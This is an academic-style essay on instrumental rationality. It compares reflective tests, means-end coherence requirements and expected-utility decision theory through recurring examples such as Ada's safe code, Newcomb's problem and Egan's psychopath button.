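Some defenders think Sobel asks for too much. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell holds that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and compares the task to ranking flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Tupa's argument seems right for some comparisons. For example, someone who has never been beaten up can know that an afternoon with a good book is better. The argument is less convincing for a choice between a religious and a secular life.

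Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices of that sort, in which the chooser would become a different person, with different loves and hates, depending on what she chose. Rosati asks why a fully informed self's judgements, even if such a self existed, should have authority over the actual person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, takes one strand of her argument to be that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. An ambitious woman who wishes she were less ambitious may not want advice from a better-informed version of her ambition. Beaulieu replies that her ideals can count among her motives, so the informed self would take them into account.

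*Against utilitarianism* quotes Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape these criticisms. Foley's theory has such a condition. To advise Ada, her reflective self needs to remember some facts about a lock, but doesn't need to find out what it is like to be anybody else.

### When to stop, and where to start

Even modest reflection has to end at some point, and the result of the test can depend on when it ends. Suppose Ada has more codes to remember than in the earlier example. After one minute she remembers changing the safe's code to 5678. After ten minutes she remembers setting a code of 2468 more recently, and thinks it is the safe's. After an hour she realises that 2468 is the code for her suitcase. Dialling 5678 passes the test after one minute, fails after ten and passes again after an hour, and each time Ada thinks she has finished reflecting.

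As Alston understands Foley, reflection continues until more of it would make no difference. This rule gives the right answer about the suitcase, but Ada can't tell when she has satisfied it. After ten minutes she would have been sure that she had. For a large decision, more reflection may always make a difference, because a person could keep finding new considerations all her life.

Loeb objects to ending reflection only at full information, when nothing remains to learn, because learning enough could take lifetimes. He argues that stopping at the science of the person's own day wouldn't help, because what was good for her would then depend implausibly on when she lived.

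Williams doesn't want a precise limit on how much reflection counts. He thinks there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and that a theory of practical reasoning should preserve this vagueness. That is sensible if the aim is to describe how people talk about reasons, but someone who has to decide whether a particular act passes a test needs a more precise limit.

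The order of thoughts can also matter. If Ada had remembered her suitcase first, she would never have mistaken 2468 for the safe's code, and stopping after ten minutes would have done no harm. On questions of fact, she can usually undo such accidents by reviewing everything she has recalled.

The effects of the order in which someone considers the facts are harder to undo when reflection also changes what she wants. A woman considering a job abroad pictures her father alone in his house, and after that the salary looks like a bribe. Had she started with the debts the salary would clear, she might have thought of her father as someone she could at last afford to visit, though the facts would be the same. Sobel's serial adviser has this problem on a far larger scale, because she brings to each life the tastes she acquired in earlier ones. One remedy is to count an act as rational only if it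 passes the test of reflection in every order. This would leave some hard choices without a verdict, which may be the correct result.

### What a usable test has to specify

Anyone who applies the reflective test to a real choice therefore has to say which beliefs the reflection starts from. For Ada, these should include memories she could recover but hasn't yet, or 5678 would fail. They shouldn't include what her friend saw yesterday.

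The test must also limit how reflection may change those beliefs. It can safely allow recall and inference. Searching the desk for a slip of paper is inquiry rather than reflection, and if the test allows it, Ada may well arrive at 9012. If the test simply gave her true beliefs about which codes work, it would be the same as the radically objective standpoint. Whatever the limit, she should judge the act as she would perform it without having reflected. Otherwise, the test will give the wrong result for Ben and the traveller.

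The stopping rule could be a fixed amount of time or the point at which further thought would change nothing. A time limit is arbitrary, and ten minutes would have been a bad choice for Ada. But other people can check whether she kept to it. The second stopping point is more faithful to Foley, but nobody can observe that she has reached it. If the order of her thoughts might affect the result, the rule should cover the order too.

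A further question is whether the agent's ends stay fixed while she reflects. David Enoch's example of a watch, quoted in the discussion below *Against utilitarianism*, illustrates a good reason to treat ends differently from beliefs about means. It makes sense to keep a watch's batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the right time were simply whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to charge them. Ada's belief about the code is like an ordinary watch, since the lock opens or stays shut regardless of what she thinks, and careful thought gives her a better chance of being right. But if a person's desires make things good for her, it is less clear what improved desires would be getting right.

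On Smith's view, reflection can change an agent's ends. According to Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Smith adds to Williams's account of deliberation the task of making one's desires systematically justifiable. Smith hopes that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all come to want the same things. Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's account but thinks these people would still want different things, because they started from different desires.

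For judging means, it seems better to hold the ends fixed. Suppose the high-school sweetheart whom the woman wants to marry would accept if she proposed. Proposing is then an effective means to her end, and she would think so on reflection. If reflection is also allowed to show her that the two of them are incompatible, she will give up that end, and proposing will no longer serve anything she wants. A friend might reasonably care more about this second result, but it is a judgement on the marriage, and her choice of means was still good.

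## Coherence between intentions and beliefs as the alternative

The main alternative to the reflective test in the philosophy of action is to consider only what Ada intends and believes now, and to count her irrational if those attitudes conflict. Unlike the reflective test, this doesn't depend on a thought she hasn't had, so nobody has to decide how long she should reflect or guess what she would conclude.

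Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says that she never intends to make one. Philosophers call this fault means-end incoherence, and she has it whether or not the car is worth buying. A would-be poisoner who never intended to get any poison would have the same fault, even though we would welcome it.

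### Means that one must intend

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable agreement that a person is means-end incoherent when she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. If only two of these conditions hold, she isn't incoherent in this way.

The British philosopher John Broome spells the requirement out more fully. In his version, which Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reproduces, rationality requires of a person that she intend a means *m* at a given time if, at that time:

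1. she intends an end *e*;
2. she believes that *e* would fail to come about if *m* did, and for that reason; and
3. she believes that *m* would fail to come about if she didn't intend it, and for that reason.

The third condition deals with necessary means that will come about anyway. In Broome's example, someone intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and believes that he has to wake at six. His neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning, so he needn't intend to wake then. Restricting the requirement to actions would handle this case, because waking isn't something he does, but it couldn't replace the third condition. Suppose a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without hurting the patient. Hurting him is something she does, yet she needn't intend it, because she will hurt him whether she intends to or not. She does have to intend to use her instruments,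 because otherwise the tooth won't come out.

She must also believe that she has to intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student knows that she will have to submit some final paperwork to get her degree, but she can trust herself to form that intention in a few years. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, a reply to his critics, Raz adds the example of a smoker who is sure that the only way to give up is to stop at once, but is still working up the nerve to do it. Raz doesn't think the smoker is irrational yet. Probably no one could specify how long he can delay before he becomes irrational.

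A further difficulty is that people can believe something without being certain of it. Suppose a man believes he will be on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. It seems reasonable for him to set off by bicycle and hope. The encyclopedia suggests that he may have the goal of arriving on time without, strictly speaking, intending to.

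With these qualifications, incoherence may be quite rare. Ada is incoherent only if she intends to open the safe, believes that she will open it only if she now intends to dial 1234, and still doesn't intend to dial it.

### Three ways out

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. There are two ways to read what rationality requires of him:

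- **Narrow scope:** if he has that intention and that belief, then rationality requires him to intend the killing.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires him to make the following true: if he has that intention and that belief, he intends the killing.

The two readings are worded almost identically, but on the narrow reading his attitudes are enough to require him to intend the murder. If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, then he ought to intend the murder just because he intends to stay in power and believes that the killing is necessary. Philosophers call this problem "bootstrapping". On the wide reading, rationality only requires him to avoid a combination of attitudes. He can do that by intending the killing, by giving up his intention to stay in power, or by ceasing to believe that the killing is necessary.

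Logic constrains beliefs in much the same way. A man who believes that it is Sunday and that the shops are always shut on Sundays can't consistently believe that they are open. But if he sees people coming out with full bags, he should give up one of his first two beliefs.

Critics object that the wide reading treats the three ways out alike. Suppose Ada intends to open the safe and believes that she can do so only if she fetches the code from a cold cellar, but she doesn't intend to go there. She could decide to go, give up on opening the safe, or stop believing that she needs to go. But if nothing has changed except her reluctance, dropping the belief would be wishful thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, giving up the end may also seem more like escaping from the requirement than complying with it.

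A defender can reply that the requirement specifies only which combinations of attitudes are incoherent, and that other rules govern how to leave them. Wishful thinking, for example, already violates the rule against changing one's beliefs without evidence. If Ada remembers that there is a second copy of the code in the kitchen, the best thing she can do is drop her belief about the cellar. The complaint about giving up the end seems even weaker, because we should want the ruler to escape the requirement in this way.

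### Whether having an end gives a reason for the means

Raz denies that an end by itself gives anyone a reason to take the means to it. A man who adopts the goal of killing somebody doesn't thereby acquire even a weak reason to buy poison. Adopting a goal can affect a person's reasons, but only if the goal was worth adopting. For example, running a marathon today matters a great deal to someone trying to run one every day in August, and much less to someone who is merely curious what it feels like.

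Broome and Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, also thought that ends don't create reasons in this way, and hoped that the wide-scope requirement would explain incoherence without implying that they do. Raz argues that the requirement fails to do this. Suppose the ruler has a reason either to give up power or to intend the killing. In Raz's view, people have reason to do whatever would make them conform to their reasons. Intending the killing would do so, and so would giving up power, so the ruler has a reason to do each.

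Broome answers with the example of a person who has a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. He could prevent the hunger by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself. By Raz's principle he has a reason to kill himself, which Broome thinks is plainly false. Raz replies that there may well be such a reason, though one too weak to be worth mentioning. But as the encyclopedia points out, Broome's side can make the same reply about the ruler, that he may have a reason for his dreadful act but an absurdly weak one.

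The objection is harder to answer if the ruler can't change his mind about staying in power, or about what that requires. He can then be coherent only by intending the killing. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what he ought to do, he ought to intend the killing. The American philosopher Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that respect. But a ruler who didn't know that his end was fixed could still deliberate carefully about it, and he would seem to be governing himself.

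A simpler reply is to give up the claim that people always ought to be coherent. Raz reports that Broome later stopped endorsing the claim that people ought to intend whatever they believe necessary to their ends. On this view, the ruler who doesn't intend the killing is incoherent in the way a sentence can be ungrammatical. Whether he has any reason to fix this in one way rather than another remains open. This position seems better because it lets us criticize his thinking without saying that he ought to intend the killing.

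### Inconsistent beliefs

We still need to explain what is wrong with the woman who won't make an offer for the car. Wallace wants an explanation that also covers people who disapprove of their own ends. A man who decides, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight may be very clever at finding the one shop that sells it. If he made no effort to find it, he would be failing at something, even though he doesn't think his end is good.

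Wallace traces the fault to inconsistent beliefs. As Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, sets out the argument, an incoherent person holds three beliefs. For the woman, they are:

1. It is possible that I will buy the car.
2. It is possible that I will buy the car only if I also intend to make an offer.
3. I don't intend to make an offer.

These can't all be true. Wallace thinks that she must hold the first because nobody can intend to do what they believe is impossible, and that she will hold the third if she is minimally self-aware. On this account, the requirement to be coherent gets its force from the requirement to have consistent beliefs.

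Brunero objects that the agent could make her beliefs consistent by forming the false belief that she intends to make an offer. Wallace replies that people aren't ordinarily mistaken about their intentions in this way. But people's beliefs about their intentions are ordinarily true because the intention comes first and the belief follows. Something other than consistency of belief must therefore require her to form the intention.

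Brunero also doubts that "possible" can mean the same thing throughout. A student who intends to pass a test but doesn't intend to study could restore consistency by deciding that passing is impossible. This would sound like an excuse, since he could still study. If "possible" instead means "possible given what I now intend", he no longer has to believe that passing is possible in order to intend it, since people sometimes notice that they don't intend the necessary means and still intend the end.

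His third objection seems to me the most damaging to Wallace, and it draws on Bratman's distinction between consistency and coherence. A person's plans are consistent if they and her beliefs could all come true together. Coherence also requires her to fill in her plans with means. Suppose Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she must study, but forgets to form the intention to study. Since she hasn't noticed the omission, she doesn't believe that she lacks this intention, and her beliefs are consistent. Her plan is still incoherent, because it leaves out studying. One could add that rationality requires her to notice what she doesn't intend, but this is plausible only for things she needs to intend, which presupposes the requirement that Wallace set out to explain.

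Broome's account deals with Alice more directly. He compares believing, which is taking a proposition to be true, with intending, which is being set to make one true. Suppose Chris intends to buy a boat and believes that he must borrow money to do it. "Chris will buy a boat" and "Chris must borrow money to buy a boat" together imply "Chris will borrow money". So he can't rationally have that intention and that belief without also intending to borrow money, whether or not he has noticed that this last intention is missing.

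Wallace objects that the same logic applies to side effects. He can't drive to his class without crushing the acorns on the street, but he needn't intend to crush them. Broome's full requirement excludes the acorns, since Wallace knows he will crush them whether he intends to or not. Brunero worries instead that someone's intentions can fit together even though he has reasoned badly about means and ends. This happens if Chris sees no reason to borrow but decides out of weakness to borrow anyway, and never notices that this leaves him no reason to buy the boat.

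### Whether there is a special instrumental norm

Raz thinks the incoherence Wallace identifies is a symptom of a problem with the person's ability to respond to the reasons she sees, and that this problem makes her less effective as an agent. A false belief that something is possible usually does harm by leading people to waste effort on it, but an incoherent person isn't making any effort.

This leads Raz to claim that there is no distinct kind of rationality concerned with means and ends. A teacher may believe that he should care about teaching well but, through weakness of will, not care. Another may care about teaching well and know that it requires detailed comments on essays, but fail to write them because of the same weakness. Only the second fails to take a means to his end, but Raz thinks that both fall short of the same standard. Chronic dithering can likewise prevent someone from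 adopting an end or from pursuing one he already has. In his view, philosophers have created a myth by treating instrumental rationality as a separate and especially unproblematic form of reason.

Raz's examples show that failures about means and failures about ends can have the same cause, but it doesn't follow that they are the same failure. A tired typist may misspell some words and leave out others, and we can tell these mistakes apart without knowing that she was tired. Similarly, we can see what is missing from Alice's plan without knowing why it is missing. To help her avoid repeating the mistake, though, we would need to know its cause, and Raz's approach is more useful for that.

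### Choosing among several means

The requirement covers only means that a person believes she must intend. Suppose Ada is sure that dialling 1234 would open the safe, but she tries her relatives' birthdays instead, thinking one of them might work. Since she doesn't believe dialling 1234 is the only way in, she isn't incoherent, though her choice is foolish.

In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Sergio Tenenbaum proposes a theory that covers more of these choices. It starts from the ends people are actively pursuing, and it implies that an agent is irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue any sufficient means to such an end. One sufficient means is enough, so a donor who posts a cheque to a charity doesn't also have to put cash in its collection box.

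Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, first objects to Tenenbaum's starting point. Someone who intends to swim in tomorrow's race, knows that he must register before the website closes, and does not intend to register is already incoherent, even if he has not yet done anything about the race. Tenenbaum allows actions to have gaps, as when a person baking a cake stops to check on the cat, and he treats forming an intention as an early stage of the pursuit. Brunero replies that if the swimmer never takes any further step, there is no action for the gap to be part of.

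He then offers a counterexample to the rule about sufficient means. Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. Blackmailing the dean would certainly work, but she refuses on principle. Instead she lobbies committee members and writes a detailed request, though she is not sure this will be enough. She knowingly forgoes the only means she believes sufficient, and she is not irrational for doing so.

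Tenenbaum's book suggests in reply that the end of someone like Patty is *trying* to get a hire, for which lobbying is sufficient. Brunero thinks this misdescribes her, since what she wants is a logician. The description would also hide conflicts between her ends. If the chair automatically joins the hiring committee, Patty can't both get a hire and stay off the committee, but she can easily *try* to get a hire and stay off it. And if she succeeds, an observer would naturally describe what she had been doing as getting a hire.

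Brunero's last objection uses a second Patty, who could get her logician just by walking to Mathematics Hall and collecting some paperwork. She has an intense phobia of the building, so she lobbies the committee instead. If her unwillingness to take the sure means changed her end from getting a logician to trying to get one, she would be as rational as the first Patty, which seems wrong. Brunero concludes that an agent needs good reasons for refusing a means she knows to be sufficient, and Tenenbaum's principles don't include an account of what counts as a good reason.

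Tenenbaum (2023) argues in *Rational Powers in Interaction* that it is far too weak to require only that people take what *might* be a sufficient means, because someone who wanted a house could satisfy this rule by doing anything he thought had some chance of getting him one. Ada's birthdays would satisfy it too. Tenenbaum's original principle is stricter, and also requires the sufficient means to be "nontrivial".

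The two Pattys are perhaps less different than Brunero suggests. Avoiding the walk may be sensible if it would terrify her for a month, but it isn't if the walk would only give her five bad minutes. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how much she minds the walk and how much it would improve her chances.

### Ada by both tests

Paul, in *Rational powers and inaction*, questions why Tenenbaum gives priority to agents who know of a sufficient means and have no significant false beliefs. Ada isn't one of them, since she is wrong about 1234, and that is why coherence and reflection give different verdicts on her. In each of these cases she starts out intending to open the safe and believing that she will open it only if she intends to dial 1234:

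| What Ada does | Is she coherent? | Does the act pass the reflective test? |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to dial 1234, and dials it | Yes | No |
| Dials 5678 on a whim, without intending to dial 1234 | No | Yes |
| Stays in her chair, intending to open the safe but not to dial | No | There is no act to test |
| Gives up on the safe | Yes | There is no longer an end to serve |

In the first case, a friend who says "You changed it, think!" criticises her belief about the code. A defender of coherence can accept the criticism but will say it concerns how she manages her beliefs, not how she gets from her end to a means. If her forgotten memory of changing the code counts as something she believes now, her beliefs may even conflict. Once she has remembered and dropped the old belief, both tests favour 5678.

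Coherence works better than the reflective test in the case where Ada stays in her chair. The reflective test applies to acts, so it doesn't by itself count someone as irrational for doing nothing. Coherence also handles Ben's case easily. He intends to order a meal without deliberating and intends to point at the first dish, and we can see that these intentions fit without imagining him reflecting.

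Neither test is much help if Ada believes 1234 will open the safe but hires a firm to cut off the door. She is coherent, because she doesn't think dialling is necessary, and she satisfies Tenenbaum's rule, because cutting off the door is sufficient. On reflection she would still think this method effective, so the reflective test excludes it only through the clause "all else being equal", which leaves open how much expense or damage is too much. To explain why she should try 1234 before paying anybody, we have to compare how much expense and damage each means involves and how likely each is to work.

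## Decision theory: expected utility and deliberation that changes beliefs

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes this comparison with numbers. A probability between 0 and 1 measures how confident Ada is that something is so, and a utility measures how much she values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities:

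*U*(*A*) = *P*(*K*₁) × *u*(*A*, *K*₁) + *P*(*K*₂) × *u*(*A*, *K*₂) + …

*A* is the act, *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on are the possible situations, which she can't influence, and *u*(*A*, *K*₁) is the utility of doing *A* in situation *K*₁. The theory recommends the act with the highest total.

Suppose that opening the safe is worth 100 to Ada, and that hiring a firm to cut off the door would cost her 60. Hiring the firm at once is then worth 40. If she is 80 per cent sure that the combination is 1234, dialling it first and calling the firm only if it fails is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or 88. Even if she gave 1234 only a 1 per cent chance, dialling first would be worth 40.6, so it would still be the better plan unless the trouble of dialling outweighed the extra 0.6.

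The same sum also works when ends compete. If Ada assigns −90 to breaking her promise to her sister not to open the safe alone, dialling first is worth −2 and she should leave the safe shut. It also applies to Patty, the department chair who wouldn't walk to Mathematics Hall. If the walk would raise her chance of hiring a logician from 60 per cent to certainty, she should go unless her dislike of the walk is more than 40 per cent as strong as her desire to hire a logician.

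Expected utility therefore provides the comparison that means-end coherence lacked. But the calculation uses whatever probabilities Ada has, over whatever options she lists. It favours 1234 before she stops to think and 5678 afterwards, and the formula does not determine whether she should stop to think.

### Coherence relative to a goal

The formula also assumes that Ada has settled preferences. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that people generally do. In one experiment Kim describes, college students considered job A, which paid $31,500 with 15 days' holiday, and job B, which paid $36,500 with 5. When asked to choose, most took B. When later asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as A, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred A to B. Psychologists have found such reversals many times, including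 with real bets, and Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences for the decision in front of them.

Decision theorists usually want all of a person's preferences to fit together across every decision she might face. Kim argues that this demand can't apply to human beings, because meeting it would mean ranking complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of each particle, and nobody can hold such a description in mind. It would be like requiring people to rank dog whistles consistently by how startling they sound, when no human can hear them. Limiting the demand to relevant details doesn't help much, since almost anything could turn out to be relevant to a move in chess or to a weekend's plans.

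Kim instead requires coherence within one decision, relative to the goal the person adopts for it. The goal determines which of the person's values count and how to trade them off. Suppose an undertrained runner's goal is to finish a marathon as long as he does himself no lasting damage. He should then prefer finishing in temporary pain to stopping in good health, and stopping in good health to finishing with a permanent injury. His general liking for success and health wouldn't be enough to determine this ranking.

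Steve, a character in Kim's examples, must choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which also guarantees him a flogging. If his goal is just to make money, he can be indifferent between them without any incoherence, a verdict that seems too lenient. Kim replies that Steve is rational about the bets but irrational about a "second-order" decision, his choice of which goal to adopt for them. A goal that also took account of pain could only have served him better.

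The reply is convincing because Steve doesn't need new values to see his mistake. He already dislikes being flogged but has failed to take this into account. Similarly, a student might have a coherent goal in each of the two job tasks, saving money in one and travelling in the other, and still lack a coherent strategy for judging job offers. But these criticisms depend on what Steve or the student would notice on reflection, so an appeal to local coherence still relies heavily on reflection.

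Plantinga objects more bluntly to demanding full coherence. In *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality*, he considers the argument that a clever enough bookmaker could guarantee that anyone with incoherent probabilities loses money. He answers that such a person can refuse to bet. Trying to become coherent might even be irrational, because it would take time from her other goals and require certainty where doubt is sensible. Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so coherence would require giving it a probability of 1 or 0. But someone who doesn't know which should presumably choose something in between.

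### When a choice is evidence

Even a perfectly coherent agent may need to reflect, because deliberating gives her evidence about what she is going to do. Usually this evidence doesn't matter. Ada, for example, learns nothing about the lock from discovering that she is about to dial 1234. But in some decisions, a person's choice is evidence about the situation she is in.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper illustrated this in 1978 with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because their appointment was always there. Suppose the man knows that Death works from a book written weeks earlier, using reliable predictions of where the man will be. Armendt explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) that if the man thinks the book probably says Damascus, he should go to Aleppo.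 But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book says Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. If he then expects to stay in Damascus, he has evidence that the book says Damascus, and Aleppo looks better again.

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that a choice should be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent takes into account that she has made it. Choosing either city fails this condition. Harper pointed out that tossing a coin meets it, because the coin leaves the man with no reason to prefer either city. However, the man may not have this option. In Paul Weirich's version, Death would know about the coin and come to find him wherever he was. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

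Ratifiability does give an answer in Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. If you decide to take only the closed box, you will expect the million to be there, and taking both will look better by a thousand. If you decide to take both, you will expect the closed box to be empty, but taking both will still look better by a thousand, so only taking both is ratifiable.

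Causal decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, since it counts only what an act would bring about. The formula above belongs to this theory, since it uses the probabilities of situations the agent can't influence. Evidential decision theory instead uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. It recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it.

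### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published a harder case for causal decision theory in 2007. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but not at the cost of his own life, and he thinks that hardly anyone but a psychopath would press such a button. Let pressing be worth +10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and let not pressing be worth 0. If *p* is his probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth

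10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*.

At first Paul is fairly sure he won't press, and he puts *p* at 0.05. Pressing is then worth 4.5, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if he decides to press and takes that as evidence about himself, *p* rises to 0.9 and pressing is worth −89. If he decides not to press, *p* returns to 0.05 and pressing looks better again, so neither choice is ratifiable.

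The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already developed a way to study such cases by treating deliberation as a gradual change of belief. On his approach, when Paul finds that pressing looks better, he becomes only somewhat more confident that he will press, revises his opinion of himself, and calculates again. Skyrms describes a rule for changing these probabilities as "seeking the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when the act looks better than what the agent currently expects from the whole decision, and if it also raises the combined probability of all such acts.

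Let *q* be Paul's probability that he will press. He thinks that 90 per cent of people who press are psychopaths and 5 per cent of those who don't are, so *p* = 0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 0.05 + 0.85*q*. Suppose that at each step he raises *q* by 0.005 for every unit that pressing is worth, and lowers it at the same rate when pressing is worth less than nothing. Starting from *q* = 0, his deliberation goes like this:

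| Step | Probability of pressing (*q*) | Probability of being a psychopath (*p*) | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.050 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.079 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.7 |
| Eventually | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0 |

When *q* reaches about 0.048, pressing and not pressing are both worth 0, and Paul has no reason to change his mind further. If he adjusted four times as fast, he would overshoot to 0.09, fall back to about 0.012, and swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts until he reached the same point. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment avoids such swings in Death in Damascus, where deliberation that seeks the good ends with each city having a probability of one half.

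This gives an exact meaning to Foley's stopping point, where more reflection would make no difference. Unlike Ada, Paul can calculate where his deliberation will end, but only because someone has given him the numbers.

### Whether a tie is an answer

Egan regards pressing as plainly irrational, so he takes causal decision theory's recommendation to press as a counterexample to the theory. Armendt replies to a case of Egan's with the same structure, in which Mary is thinking of shooting a rival. A brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. At first Mary thinks she would hit her rival, so shooting looks good, but a decision to shoot would be evidence that she has the lesion and would miss. Armendt argues that Egan judges the theory by advice based on Mary's earlier beliefs. Once she thinks she has the lesion, the theory recommends not shooting. It may seem obvious that she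 shouldn't shoot because people follow her deliberation for one step and then stop, when another step would make shooting look better again.

On Armendt's view, the rational act is the one the agent's beliefs favour when deliberation ends, whenever that is. If Paul has to act at the start, he should press. If he has to act just after becoming convinced that he will press, he shouldn't. If he reaches the tie, he may do either.

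James Joyce, an American philosopher, thinks that Paul shouldn't act on his initial beliefs when he can easily form better ones. His full-information requirement says that an agent must take into account any freely available evidence that bears on a decision before making it. This demands much less than the idealised full information in theories of a person's good, because it covers only evidence the agent can easily get. Paul's own leanings are evidence of that kind, so he must take them into account until they give him no new information. As Armendt describes Joyce's view, causal decision theory recommends all along what it would recommend at the tie, and Paul should then just pick.

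The philosopher Frank Arntzenius also favours the tie, but his reason is that foreseeable regret counts against a decision. In his view, an ideally rational person is always in the balanced state, and the step-by-step account of deliberation only helps us see that such a state exists. He identifies a "mixed" decision with the agent's probabilities for her own acts, so Paul's decision would be to assign a probability of about 0.048 to pressing.

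That decision is stable, but Paul still has to press or refrain, and he will have grounds for regret either way. If he refrains, *p* falls to 0.05 and he will think pressing would have been better by 4.5. If he presses, *p* rises to 0.9 and he will think refraining would have been better by 89. Armendt accepts foreseeable regret as unavoidable in cases like this and doesn't count it against the act. But the difference between 4.5 and 89 seems a good explanation of why so many people would refrain, and we miss it if we are told only that the options tie.

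Schwarz holds that, under causal decision theory, a rational agent in Paul's position should become undecided about pressing, and unsure whether he is a psychopath, rather than decide to press. This seems the best description of the tie, as long as it isn't taken as advice. Schwarz also asks whether all such states of indecision are acceptable, only those that deliberation could reach, or only the best by some measure. He prefers the last answer.

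In the Damascus case, "pick either" is a good answer, because the man has no more reason to fear one city than the other. That answer is harder to accept in the button case, where Egan thinks Paul must not press. A theory that treats pressing and not pressing as tied permits Paul to press, so it still conflicts with Egan's view, though less sharply than a theory that recommends pressing.

We could narrow it by giving more weight to Paul's fear of a large loss. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that attention to risk-aversion might make the button less troubling for causal decision theorists. As a crude illustration, suppose that Paul counts the possible loss double. Pressing is then worth 10 − 210*p*, which is already −0.5 when *p* is 0.05, so he won't press and will have no reason to reconsider, and the tie disappears. But this result depends on the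 numbers. If Paul began with *p* at 0.01, he would drift towards a tie again, at a lower probability of pressing.

Another option is to switch to evidential decision theory, which assigns pressing a value of −89 throughout and so consistently recommends against it. The drawback is that it also recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against causal decision theory, and that they don't refute it if Newcomb's problem doesn't. But according to *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), which defends the theory, renewed attention to such cases has led other philosophers to propose many modifications to it or reject it outright.

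### What reflection costs

Joyce's requirement covers only free evidence. In a well-known 1967 proof, the British statistician I. J. Good showed that if an agent can make a free observation before choosing, and will use what she learns to maximise expected utility, then waiting for it never has a lower expected utility than choosing now. Waiting has a higher expected utility if some possible result would lead her to a different and better choice.

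Suppose Ada's lock shuts down for a day after one wrong code, and opening it today is worth 100. She is sure the code is either 1234 or 5678, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If she dials now, her best choice is 1234, which has an expected value of 60. If she would certainly remember the right code after a minute's thought, then thinking first has an expected value of 100, because she will dial whichever code she remembers, so the minute is worth 40. Even if her memory were much worse, thinking first would have an expected value of at least 60, since she could always ignore the result and dial 1234.

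Good's proof concerns observations, and it assumes that the agent has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows. Such an agent would gain nothing from an hour of pure calculation. Ada hasn't drawn every such conclusion, so to apply the proof to her we have to treat her memory as a source she can consult but whose contents she doesn't yet know.

It also requires that her present probabilities equal the average of those she expects to have later. Ada meets this condition, because she gives probability 0.6 to becoming certain of 1234, but Paul doesn't. He starts by putting *p* at 0.05 and can work out that deliberation will raise it to 0.091. So Good's result helps Joyce less with the button than it first appears to. Joyce can still say that Paul shouldn't act on beliefs he knows he is about to revise, which is plausible without any theorem. Arntzenius would add that an ideally rational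 Paul would have had the later beliefs from the start.

Thinking always takes some time or effort. If the room is filling with smoke and a minute's delay would lose Ada more than 40, she should dial 1234 at once, even though dialling it fails the reflective test. More generally, Armendt holds that an agent should continue deliberating only while the expected utility of doing so is at least as high as that of acting now. He likes the advice to just pick for the same reason. Finding the exact balance point can be very hard when there are many options and awkward numbers, and someone who recognises that she is heading for a tie can save herself the trouble.

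But Ada had to estimate that a minute's thought was worth 40, and estimating takes time too. She might ask whether the estimate was worth making, and then whether that question was worth asking. If rationality required her to settle each of these questions before acting, she would never reach the lock.

Kim discusses a similar regress, in which Steve chooses a goal for his decision, then a goal for choosing that goal, and so on. Kim is sceptical that rationality requires anyone to continue the regress. If it does, Steve could stop by adopting a goal that justifies its own adoption. For example, if he aims to be a good son and judges every higher-order choice of goals by that aim too, he will reach the same answer at each level. Kim admits that this isn't always possible, because a man prone to sabotaging himself might know that aiming to be a good son would make him a worse one.

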